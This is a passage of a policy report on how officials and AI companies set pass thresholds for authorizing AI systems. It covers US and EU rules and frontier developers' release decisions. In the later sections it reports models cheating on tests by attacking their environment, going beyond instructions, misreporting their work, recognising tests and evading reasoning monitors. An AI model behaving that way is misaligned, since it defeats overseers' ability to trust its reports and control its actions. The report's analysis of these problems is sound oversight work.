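Only one of these eight models would pass under a 1% limit, while four would pass under a 5% limit and five under a 10% limit. The bottom three fail under all three limits, so an official can be fairly confident about excluding them. An official can be much less confident about choosing between Astra and Sol under a 1% limit.

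Each rate is an average over 25 scenarios. Astra could have reached 0.8% by cheating occasionally in every scenario, or by cheating in a fifth of the runs in one scenario and never in the others. The gap between Astra and Sol could come entirely from a difference of 7.5 percentage points in one scenario. A model could get a rate of about 4% by cheating every time in one scenario and hardly ever elsewhere. The average would badly mislead an agency whose work resembled that scenario, so the agency should ask for the results by scenario.

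Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times, but as with repeated benchmark questions, that can't replace a broader set of scenarios.

Undetected cheating could also change a close verdict. The UK AI Security Institute treats the cheating rates from its own tests as lower bounds, because the AI monitor that looks for cheating may miss some of it. If Gray Swan's scoring missed more than a fifth of Astra's cheating, Astra's true rate would be above 1%.

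The tracker covers other hazards too, so it also shows how much the combining rule matters. For chemical and biological weapons, Gray Swan reports the chance that a single attack gets past a model's safeguards:

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Cheating | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% | 6.6% |

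Only Astra passes if every rate has to be below 3%, but Sol also passes if the threshold applies only to the average, because its low cheating rate offsets its weaker biological safeguards. There seems to be little reason for an official to accept that exchange, since a low rate of cheating on office tasks doesn't protect anyone from a biological weapon.

The tracker has 17 benchmarks. If an agency required a model to pass every one, and a good model had an independent 90% chance of passing each, it would meet the requirement only about 17% of the time. The agency would do better to choose the few benchmarks that match how it will use the model and set a separate limit for each.

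## Government rules and what agencies did with them

Government rules in the US and the EU mostly leave it to the organization that builds or uses an AI system to set the limit for each test and decide what happens when the system misses it. The organization has to test the system, keep records and, under the US rules, name a person who accepts the risk, but it seldom has to meet a specific numerical limit. The thresholds that governments do set tend to be trigger thresholds, which determine whether a system has to follow the rules at all.

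### What US civilian agencies must do before deployment

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, sets the rules for civilian agencies. Its 2025 memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, has special requirements for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies that use it must test it before deployment, write an impact assessment, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight, offer appeals and collect feedback.

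The tests have to reflect the results an agency expects in the real world. An agency that can't see inside a vendor's model may send it questions and observe the answers, or give the vendor test data and get the results back. The second option is riskier because the vendor evaluates its own model and keeps the test questions. OMB separately encourages agencies to check that vendors haven't trained their models on the test data.

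OMB sets no minimum accuracy, maximum attack success rate or confidence level, and it doesn't require agencies to choose their thresholds before they test. An agency must have a plan to stop using a system that isn't performing at an "appropriate level", but the agency decides what that level is. A single threshold for the whole government would make little sense, because the same rules cover software that helps doctors review colonoscopies and software that removes personal details from documents. OMB could still have required each agency to write down its own threshold in advance. The closest requirement is the impact assessment, which must compare the expected benefits of the AI with the agency's existing process. The agency can support that comparison with specific metrics, but a qualitative analysis is enough.

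### Two separate signatures

The person who accepts the risk must sign each impact assessment. First, a reviewer from the same agency who did not help develop the system must look for concerns or gaps, and the signer must see any comments. The signer can still accept the risk even if the reviewer raised concerns.

If the benefits agency were a US federal agency, OMB would require it to test its assistant but wouldn't require the assistant to pass. The responsible official could sign the authorization without a waiver or asking anyone outside the agency, even though the assistant missed its 92% accuracy threshold because the lower confidence bound was 91.5%.

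Agencies need this signature in addition to an authorization to operate, because OMB treats accepting the risk of an AI use as separate from authorizing an information system. It wants officials at the "lowest appropriate level" to accept AI risk, and encourages agencies to choose someone accountable for the results of the work the AI supports. At the benefits agency, the chief information officer might authorize the computer system while the head of housing payments accepts the risk of wrong answers.

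The head of housing payments probably understands better than anyone how a wrong answer harms a claimant. But that person also has the strongest reason to want the assistant running, and Srivastava's R-BED rules would bar a business owner from approving a system that could cause severe harm. If the decision is split, each official might assume the other has dealt with hidden instructions in uploaded letters.

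### Waivers, pilots and reclassification

An agency's chief AI officer can waive some of OMB's requirements after concluding in writing that meeting them would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer can't delegate this decision, and must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify every year that it is still valid. The agency also publishes a summary. Waivers apply to required practices, such as testing or independent review, rather than to poor test scores.

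Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. The agency must still apply the practices where practicable and let people opt out where possible. OMB doesn't define "limited". An agency could make the limit concrete by capping users and time, as the earlier GOV.UK Chat pilot did.

The largest exemption comes from deciding that a system isn't high-impact. OMB lists uses it presumes to be high-impact, including facial recognition in law enforcement and handling benefits applications. An official can rebut the presumption by explaining in writing why the output isn't a principal basis for a decision. The chief AI officer can overrule that finding, and the agency has to publish a summary of it.

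Two careful officials could classify the benefits assistant differently. The agency might argue that the assistant only gives information and that caseworkers decide every claim. OMB does say that AI can be part of a decision process without being a principal basis for the decision. But it also says that human oversight doesn't settle the classification, and a claimant who is wrongly told that part-time work would end a housing payment may never apply, in which case no caseworker would review the claim.

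Reclassifying a system as not high-impact exempts it from all seven required practices, while a waiver exempts it only from those listed in the waiver. OMB also requires yearly certification for waivers but not for findings that a system isn't high-impact. An agency that finds one requirement difficult may therefore have less paperwork if it can justify reclassifying the system.

### What happened at the April 2026 deadline

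Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the practices in place for their high-impact AI or safely stop using it. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies and reported the results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The table combines the agencies' replies with their published inventories of AI uses.

| Agency | Position shortly after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired or moved back to pre-deployment four uses |
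| Labor | Reported all practices in place; listed one high-impact use |
| State | Retired one high-impact use that had been in a pilot; gave no information about appeals for two others |
| NASA | Had not finished the independent review or monitoring protocols for its one high-impact use |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records system as not high-impact; had not met all the requirements for its one deployed high-impact use |
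| Energy | Reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools as not high-impact; waived independent review for a document-search tool |
| General Services Administration | Published an inventory without risk levels |
| National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration | Identified no high-impact uses |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Had not published updated inventories |

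The Department of Veterans Affairs had by far the most high-impact uses in this group and completed the fields for all of them, which suggests the requirements were workable. But a completed field shows that the department described a practice, not that the system performed well. A NASA spokesperson said the agency's one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, although its inventory listed two of the practices as unfinished.

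FedScoop's account contains no test scores. Agencies retired some systems, but an outsider can't tell whether any failed a test or the agency just didn't think the system was worth the extra work. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued anything that fell short of federal standards, but gave no examples.

The reclassifications may well have been correct. Copilot is general office software, and a tool that drafts emails usually isn't a principal basis for a decision about someone's rights. FedScoop found only three reclassifications, compared with the 90 uses that Veterans Affairs kept in the high-impact group, so this isn't strong evidence of widespread avoidance. The Department of Energy's waiver is odder, because it covered a tool that the department had already classified as not high-impact and that apparently didn't need a waiver.

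The missing inventories are more troubling. Department of Homeland Security agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and match their faces against a database. OMB's high-impact list clearly covers such a system, yet the department had published no update on its compliance. A partial government shutdown had disrupted the department's work for more than 50 days, but agencies had known the deadline for a year, and Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that they had been working on largely similar requirements since March 2024.

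### When a threshold decides which rules apply

The high-impact definition works as a trigger threshold without a number. Only systems that meet it need the seven practices. Agencies classify their own systems, and they have a reason to classify a borderline system as not high-impact because it then avoids those practices. If that classification is wrong, the result resembles a false pass, except that the system may not have been tested.

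A second review of an agency's classification could correct the error of labeling a system low-impact when it isn't, which more careful testing can't do. OMB lets chief AI officers revisit any finding, but they also have a duty to promote AI adoption. An outside body could check a random sample of the systems that agencies called low-impact. That would require complete inventories with risk levels, which some agencies haven't published.

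Another remedy is to reduce the work an agency saves by reclassifying a system. A rule could require every agency to run a short accuracy test on every system that deals with the public. The result might also show that the classification was wrong, but agencies would spend time testing many harmless tools.

### How US defence organizations set their standards

OMB's memorandum doesn't cover AI in national security systems, so the US Department of Defense relies mostly on its own rules. Under the cybersecurity guide it published in July 2025, authorizing officials weigh test results alongside the security review results, the mission, and the actions the AI will perform. The guide sets no expectations for how well the AI should perform. Each defense organization sets its own risk tolerance, so two organizations could reach different decisions from the same results while both following the rules.

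A team can adapt the recommended safeguards to its system, but it can't skip steps in the process, and it must record any departures so that the authorizing official sees them. If a departure creates a risk that nobody has reduced, the team must track that risk in a plan until it is closed. The official can therefore accept a shortfall, but the record should show it.

In August 2025, NIST proposed a set of "control overlays", which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of AI, such as chat assistants and agents. Many controls in that catalogue have blanks for an organization to fill in, such as how often to scan for weaknesses. The overlays would help agencies use more consistent safeguards, but the proposal didn't include a required accuracy or a maximum attack success rate.

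Under the DoD (2024) testing manual, developers are expected to repeat training and checking until a model reaches the performance level set by the system's requirements process. Testers must hold back a separate dataset that developers never see, to keep a model from passing only because it was tried repeatedly on the same data. This dataset should resemble real operations and include unfamiliar cases, such as vehicles photographed in weather absent from the training data.

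Under the manual, testers measure how many of a model's alarms are correct and how many real cases it finds. They must also include attacks that corrupt the model's data or trick it into a wrong answer. But the manual excludes generative AI until testing methods mature, so the department's most specific testing rules don't cover the assistants and agents that many organizations now want to use.

DoD's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains why even the AI that the manual covers is difficult to test. Model outputs are hard to predict and can change when the input changes slightly, and developers often update the system while testers are still examining it. Comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, so officials can't easily generalize from particular tests to the decision they have to make. The guidebook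 advises testers to get involved early, make sure requirements are testable, and use mathematical proofs alongside physical tests.

Independent scrutiny also depends on whether a system is on an oversight list, because the department's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves exceptions to the manual only for listed systems. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that in February 2026, the list included 15 of roughly 110 programmes on one fast-track route for new weapons. These figures cover weapons in general, so the share for AI systems could be higher or lower.

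### The cost of slow approval

Strict approval can also harm people. *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a study of how the military authorizes software, quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that civilians had died because of faulty software. Fixes for known problems had been waiting for authorization. This is one person's account, but it shows that wrongly failing a system, or delaying it for a long time, can do as much harm as wrongly passing one.

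Carroll found no reliable figures on how long authorization takes, overall or at each stage, so nobody can calculate how much delay a stricter threshold would add. Carroll also argues that the current process is slow without being especially safe, because few assessors understand the software, the threats, the mission and the paperwork equally well. An assessor without that range of knowledge may check that a test report exists but be unable to judge whether the test was sound.

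Carroll recommends that organizations publish their most important security requirements and say which officials have authority over which systems. A company could then find out what its product must achieve and who will judge it before building it. Carroll would also let an authorization from one part of the military count automatically in others for defined classes of system. At present, using the same software for a different mission needs a separate authorization, because the people, data and procedures differ. That requirement causes delay, but it also reflects a limit on what the first tests could show.

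### The common framework that Congress ordered

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) orders a team from across the Defense Department to develop a common framework for assessing the department's AI models, with performance standards, testing procedures and security requirements. The team must match the required level of performance to the risk of each use. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold consider this framework one of the most notable of the act's nearly two dozen AI provisions, many of which aim to speed up adoption.

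The law sets four deadlines:

| Task | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up the team | 1 June 2026 |
| Name organizations to lead on each area of use | 1 January 2027 |
| Finish the framework | 1 June 2027 |
| Assess all major AI systems | 1 January 2028 |

The framework is therefore not due for another six months, and until it arrives, defence organizations can keep setting their own standards. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer leads the team. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) that this officer's work on responsible AI faced workforce and collaboration problems. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reports that the office overseeing responsible use had filled only three of its ten posts by February. By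 then, the department had counted 378 uses of AI. These staffing figures don't show that the framework will be late, but seven months is a short time to assess every major system.

The law also sets a threshold for which systems it covers. A "major" system must have at least 500 users in the department each year, support military operations or other departmental work, and be tied to an information system whose failure or compromise could do serious damage. A tool that helps 40 analysts choose targets would fall outside this definition, however dangerous its mistakes, while a personnel tool with 5,000 users could meet it. The number of users is easy to count and hard to dispute, but it is a poor measure of how much harm one wrong output can do. Congress also didn't specify what should happen to a system that does badly in its assessment.

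### The EU's demand for thresholds set in advance

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act goes further than the US rules. It requires providers of high-risk systems, usually the companies that develop them, to test the systems before sale or use against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" they have defined in advance. The thresholds must suit the system's purpose, and the remaining risk must be acceptable.

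The Act doesn't define "probabilistic threshold." "Fewer than 1% wrong answers, at 95% confidence" would surely qualify. A 1% limit on the observed error rate, a weaker rule, might also qualify.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. Robustness here mainly means coping with errors, faults and unexpected situations. Cybersecurity includes resisting people who tamper with the training data or craft inputs to cause mistakes. The Act sets no numerical levels for these requirements, so Paul and Nandy proposed a formula for the robustness threshold.

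For most of the uses on the Act's high-risk list, the provider checks its own compliance, so it sets the threshold, runs the test and is the first to judge a result that misses it. The Act requires the provider to keep dated and signed test reports, which regulators can demand to see. A company that lowers its threshold after a bad result would have to explain the change or falsify the record. These reports give a regulator more evidence than M-25-21 does, since an American agency may never have written down a threshold.

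The EU has the same problem as OMB with systems on the borderline of high-risk. A provider can decide for itself that a system on the high-risk list isn't actually high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, though it has to document that decision.

The EU has postponed these articles, so nobody knows yet how well they work. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring, credit and public benefits, 16 months later than first planned. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts and toys.

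Late technical standards were a major reason for the delay. The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to turn the Act's general requirements into methods that companies can follow. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act the standard covers. The work fell behind its 2025 schedule, and the first draft to reach public consultation, in October 2025, covered quality management. Even a finished standard on accuracy may specify how to measure performance but let providers set the required value, because one number can't suit both a hiring tool and a lift.

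### A classified threshold for hacking ability

In June 2026, the White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, ordered a classified test of how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations. A model that reaches a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

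This is a trigger threshold, so a high score isn't a pass. Under a voluntary framework, the developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The developer and the government also jointly choose which partners get early access, so that operators of hospitals, banks and power grids can strengthen their defences. The order rules out using any of this to create a mandatory licence, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the result as a de facto licensing system.

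Because the danger is missing a capable model, the government should treat uncertainty differently than it would in a safety test. Suppose the threshold were 50% of a set of hacking tasks, and a model solved 18 of 40, or 45%. Its score would be below the threshold, but the upper 95% confidence bound would be about 59%. A cautious official would treat the model as covered, or at least test it further. The same caution applies to how testers run the model, since it may solve tasks it first failed if given better tools or more attempts. Whether the NSA allows for these uncertainties is secret.

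The White House completed the framework by its August deadline, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. It wouldn't disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using the framework, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. It later declined to release key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite an agreement in September, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

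The government has good reasons to keep the test itself secret. Published tasks could end up in training data, and foreign governments might learn from them which attacks American officials fear most. A developer that knew the exact threshold could adjust its model, or the version it submitted, to score just below it.

These reasons are weaker for the rest of the framework. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, notes that the order doesn't explain which factors will determine the threshold, and argues that public confidence depends on balancing security with transparency and oversight by Congress. Secrecy also gives an advantage to companies that have read the rules, because they can plan their releases around a possible 30-day wait. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the government largely left open-source developers out of its preview of the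 framework.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes having the NSA both set the standard and decide which models meet it. The NSA has to consult other officials, but no outside expert can catch a mistake. If the tasks are too easy, too hard or badly scored, the NSA would have to notice the error itself.

The federation proposes that research centres with security clearance, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres don't depend on money from AI developers, and they already have the staff and secure buildings. But they work under contract to the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, so they would be less independent of the NSA, whose standard they would be checking, than of the developers. They would still be more likely than the NSA to find a flaw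 in its test, and the test could remain secret.

The government could also publish the decision rule without publishing the tasks. It could disclose how many tasks there are, how many attempts a model gets, whether officials use the score or a confidence bound, and how often the test has misclassified models of known ability. These details wouldn't help anyone carry out a cyberattack, but they would let outsiders calculate how often the test is likely to miss a dangerous model. Carroll similarly argues for publishing security requirements, because a clear standard doesn't have to expose a system's weaknesses.

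## Release decisions by frontier AI companies

Government testing of new models in the US is voluntary, so the companies that build the most capable ones still make their own release decisions. Many have published safety frameworks for these decisions. The frameworks are fairly clear about which abilities call for extra safeguards, but much less clear about when those safeguards are good enough. Outsiders can therefore see which models a company approved or rejected, but often can't check whether it applied the same standard to each.

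### Two thresholds in each framework

Under a typical framework, the company first tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. If it can, the model has reached a trigger threshold and needs stronger safeguards. The company then has to show that those safeguards work well enough, which requires a pass threshold.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes how a threshold for a model's capabilities should relate to a threshold for its safeguards. For example, if a model can complete half of a set of hacking tasks, a company's framework might require safeguards that stop 99% of attempts to misuse it. The company should be able to explain why meeting the safeguard threshold keeps the residual risk within its tolerance, and it should pause development or release if it can't meet that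 threshold.

The leading developers' frameworks set loose thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines its two trigger levels, High and Critical, in words. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI doesn't say how many systems count as "many". It can release such a model once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which is also a matter of judgement.

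Google DeepMind's framework covers more kinds of danger than most, including harmful manipulation and AI that speeds up AI research. But Stelling and colleagues found that it relies heavily on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its framework with a third version and dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, has criticized the company for dropping them. Without a commitment to pause, the company can go ahead with a model that misses the pass threshold.

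### How OpenAI approved GPT-6 Astra

In early August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its next model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It expanded its testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Acting before it had proof was a sensible way to use a trigger threshold, because missing a dangerous model would probably be worse than testing a harmless one for a few extra weeks.

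By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public between June and August. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unreported flaws. In assessments led by human experts, it escaped a hardened browser's protections and, separately, gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

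A fixed threshold on ExploitBench would have helped little here. A perfect score shows the test has become too easy, and possible leaks made that score hard to interpret. The experts' findings were better evidence, but they came from an open-ended search that doesn't produce a score.

In OpenAI's tests of safeguards against jailbreaks for hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI didn't say what refusal rate would have been too low.

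An attacker who got past the refusals would still face other safeguards, such as classifiers that look for misuse and limits on who can use the most advanced hacking features. *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, sorts safeguards into five groups, including training the model to behave well, detecting misuse and controlling access. A refusal rate mostly measures the first of these. A pass threshold for the whole system would require testing the safeguards together.

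OpenAI also had to consider harm that Astra might cause without a malicious user. It gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol extremely difficult or impossible hacking tasks in a simulated environment, where they could cheat by attacking the systems around them. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. This result may not hold outside such tests, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than in use. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as already highly aware of when it was being tested.

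OpenAI released Astra in September as GPT-6 Astra. It had been revising its safety rules while applying them. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework and that its new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%. There may have been good reasons for both changes, but a changing standard makes it harder to tell whether a model met it.

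### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and would go beyond its instructions without checking back.

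Kanchwala, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which measured whether it stayed within its authorized scope and whether it accurately reported what it had done. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*, reports that the model was also meant to be much better at working without human help. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that it had become more persistent, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorized behaviour. The model's greater autonomy and its worse results may be related, because a persistent agent that is blocked is more likely to find another way to finish the task, including ways its user would have forbidden.

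This decision is good evidence that OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, can stop a launch. It is weaker evidence about the pass threshold, because OpenAI named the qualities on which the model fell short but does not appear to have published the model's scores or the scores required to pass.

Kanchwala's account suggests that OpenAI compared the model with its predecessor. This rule is practical, but it can let standards slip gradually. If each new model is allowed to be one percentage point worse than the last, performance could fall ten points over ten releases without any model failing. Paul and Nandy's formula prevents this by adding a fixed minimum to the comparison.

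In November, OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, along with a smaller one called Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes how the company tested them. According to Mowshowitz's summary, both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. This sounds similar to one of the problems that kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release.

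There could be a good explanation. The decline may have been small, or GPT-6.2 Astra may have been much better at staying within its scope. It had the lowest cheating rate of 20 models in Gray Swan's test, which gives some support to the second explanation. But an outsider can't tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra missed or OpenAI lowered the standard between September and November. A published limit for inaccurate reports would have settled the question.

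The tests also showed that both models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, so OpenAI adjusted the point at which they refuse high-risk requests. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that equal scores therefore mean OpenAI is falling behind, because the tests have become more misleading and the challenge harder. How far behind depends on how differently the model behaves when it thinks it isn't being tested, which the scores alone don't measure.

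GPT-6.2 Astra reached three of OpenAI's trigger thresholds: Critical for cybersecurity, High for biological and chemical abilities, and High for AI self-improvement. It was the first model OpenAI had released to reach the last of these. Reaching a trigger threshold did not count as failing a test, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra did fail one by missing a pass threshold for behaviour.

OpenAI now also applies such a threshold before its own staff use a model. Its *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra describes a "blocking alignment evaluation process" at this stage. The earlier check makes sense because a model that acts outside its limits can do damage inside the company months before any customer sees it.

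### xAI's numerical limits

In August 2025 xAI, the developer of Grok, published a framework that, unusually, set numerical limits for release. A model could be released only if it answered fewer than one in 20 restricted requests, such as requests for help with weapons, and was dishonest less than half the time on MASK. That test first records a model's answers without pressure, then pressures it to contradict them.

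These limits are easy to apply but much harder to justify. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, an attacker would succeed at least once in 20 attempts about 64% of the time. That might be tolerable if the answer repeats what is in a library book, but not if it supplies a missing step for making a nerve agent. Pooling all restricted requests into one rate makes this worse. If 40 of 1,000 requests concern nerve agents, a model that answers all 40 and refuses the rest passes with an answer rate of 4%.

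The limit for dishonesty is even harder to defend as a level of tolerable risk. A model that lies in 49% of the test cases would pass, and few organizations would keep an employee who lied that often. The limit may reflect what models could achieve at the time. MASK measures what a model says under pressure, so a good score wouldn't rule out deception in the course of its work, which OpenAI found in GPT-6.1 Astra.

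One company's threshold can't be applied directly to another company's model, because their tests may differ. Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of OpenAI's jailbreak requests, which is above xAI's limit of 5%. OpenAI's requests were designed to get around refusals, so a model could easily do worse on them than another model does on a list of plain restricted requests, and still be harder to misuse than that other model.

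A company can also remove a threshold it has published. According to Stelling and colleagues, an earlier draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds, and the August version left them out. Grok 4, which xAI had released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking ability. The sequence doesn't prove that xAI dropped the thresholds because of Grok 4. An explanation published with the change would have helped readers judge whether it did.

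### Accepting a conclusion but not the evidence for it

Anthropic argued in a risk report that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning from its models pursuing aims that nobody intended. In October, METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, said its best guess was that this was correct. But it based that view mainly on the models' limited abilities, and it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

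Stelling and colleagues write that a developer can argue a model is safe because it is unable to do serious harm, because safeguards would stop it, or because it is unlikely to try. METR mostly relied on the first argument. By contrast, Anthropic had insisted in August that its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

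METR also wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A reassuring report is weak evidence of low risk if the methods would be almost as likely to produce one when the risk is high. Suppose a reader starts with a 5% belief that the risk is high, and the methods would produce a reassuring report in 90% of cases where the risk is low and 80% of cases where it is high. Reading the report would lower that belief only to about 4.5%. The reader could reasonably agree that the risk is low, but would have been almost as confident of that before reading the report.

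The weakness is more serious for a more capable model. If the model's abilities raised the starting belief to 30%, an equally reassuring report would lower it only to about 28%. An official who accepts METR's reasoning should therefore let the authorization expire when a substantially more capable model arrives. Anthropic had already moved on to Claude Fable 5.1 by the time METR published its review.

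METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because it had seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public report. Someone who read only that report would probably have trusted the monitoring too much.

### How much the frameworks commit companies to

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher first assessed the governance criteria and another assessed the rest, then two more checked all the scores for consistency. The scale ran from 0%, for a framework that didn't mention a practice, to 100%, for one that described it to the highest possible standard.

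| | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks and setting thresholds | Safeguards | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of all 12 | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best score on every criterion | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

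The bottom row shows what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on each criterion. Even that company would score poorly on analysing risks and setting thresholds. All 12 companies scored below 25% for defining a risk tolerance, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. xAI set numerical limits but scored no higher on thresholds than Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

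Most of these companies' frameworks also leave it unclear who makes the final decision to authorize a system. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and only Anthropic described such a role in detail.

These scores measure documents, so a company with careful but unpublished practices could score badly. A company could also earn credit for a threshold far too high to catch anything. The ranking depends on the choice of criteria too. Meta scored slightly above Google DeepMind here, but another project, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5% because it looked at a wider range of safety work. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The scores for Anthropic are out of date because they cover the version of its framework that it replaced in February 2026.

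California has since given these documents some legal force. Under a state law, SB 53, large developers must publish a framework and can be fined up to $1 million per violation. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe this approach as one in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed the frameworks should be.

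If California enforces whatever commitments companies write without requiring a minimum of detail, it will penalize the companies that set precise thresholds. A company that promises to keep misuse below 1% has plainly broken its promise at 2%, but one that promises "appropriate" safeguards can argue about what the word means.

Companies can also keep separate documents for legal compliance and for their own decisions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its legal duties, while its Preparedness Framework still sets out the company's own approach, which may go further than the law requires. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, which Stelling and colleagues found less comprehensive than the company's voluntary policy. A company's stricter commitments may therefore be in its voluntary policy, which is harder to enforce.

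### Whether companies act on outside findings

A framework that allows for judgement should at least respond when tests find problems. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026 by Harvard's Belfer Center, examined whether companies act on problems that outsiders find. It covered 449 evaluation reports that governments, universities and evaluation groups published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 findings, of which 211 described a possible safety hazard in an identifiable model or developer. The researchers considered 179 of those 211 significant.

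They found public responses in which the company named a specific fix, such as a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and credited the finding for only 25 of the 179, or 14%. Governments and other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 hazards in some form, but only one case led to binding action.

Companies may still have acted on some of the other 86% of significant findings. A developer may fix a weakness without announcing it, particularly if describing the fix would help attackers, or may announce the fix without saying who reported the weakness. The researchers also had to judge which findings were significant and which responses were proportionate. Even a documented fix may not have resulted from the outside finding, because the company's own testers may have found the same problem.

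Still, an unannounced repair is of limited use to anyone else who has to authorize a system. If the benefits agency reads that deceptive prompts can make a model reveal personal data, it needs to know whether the version it plans to use still has that weakness. Without a public response, the agency must assume it does or pay for its own test. The Belfer Center researchers suggest formal procedures for responding to findings and checking repairs, like those for food, medicines and transport.

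### Fixed numbers or judgement

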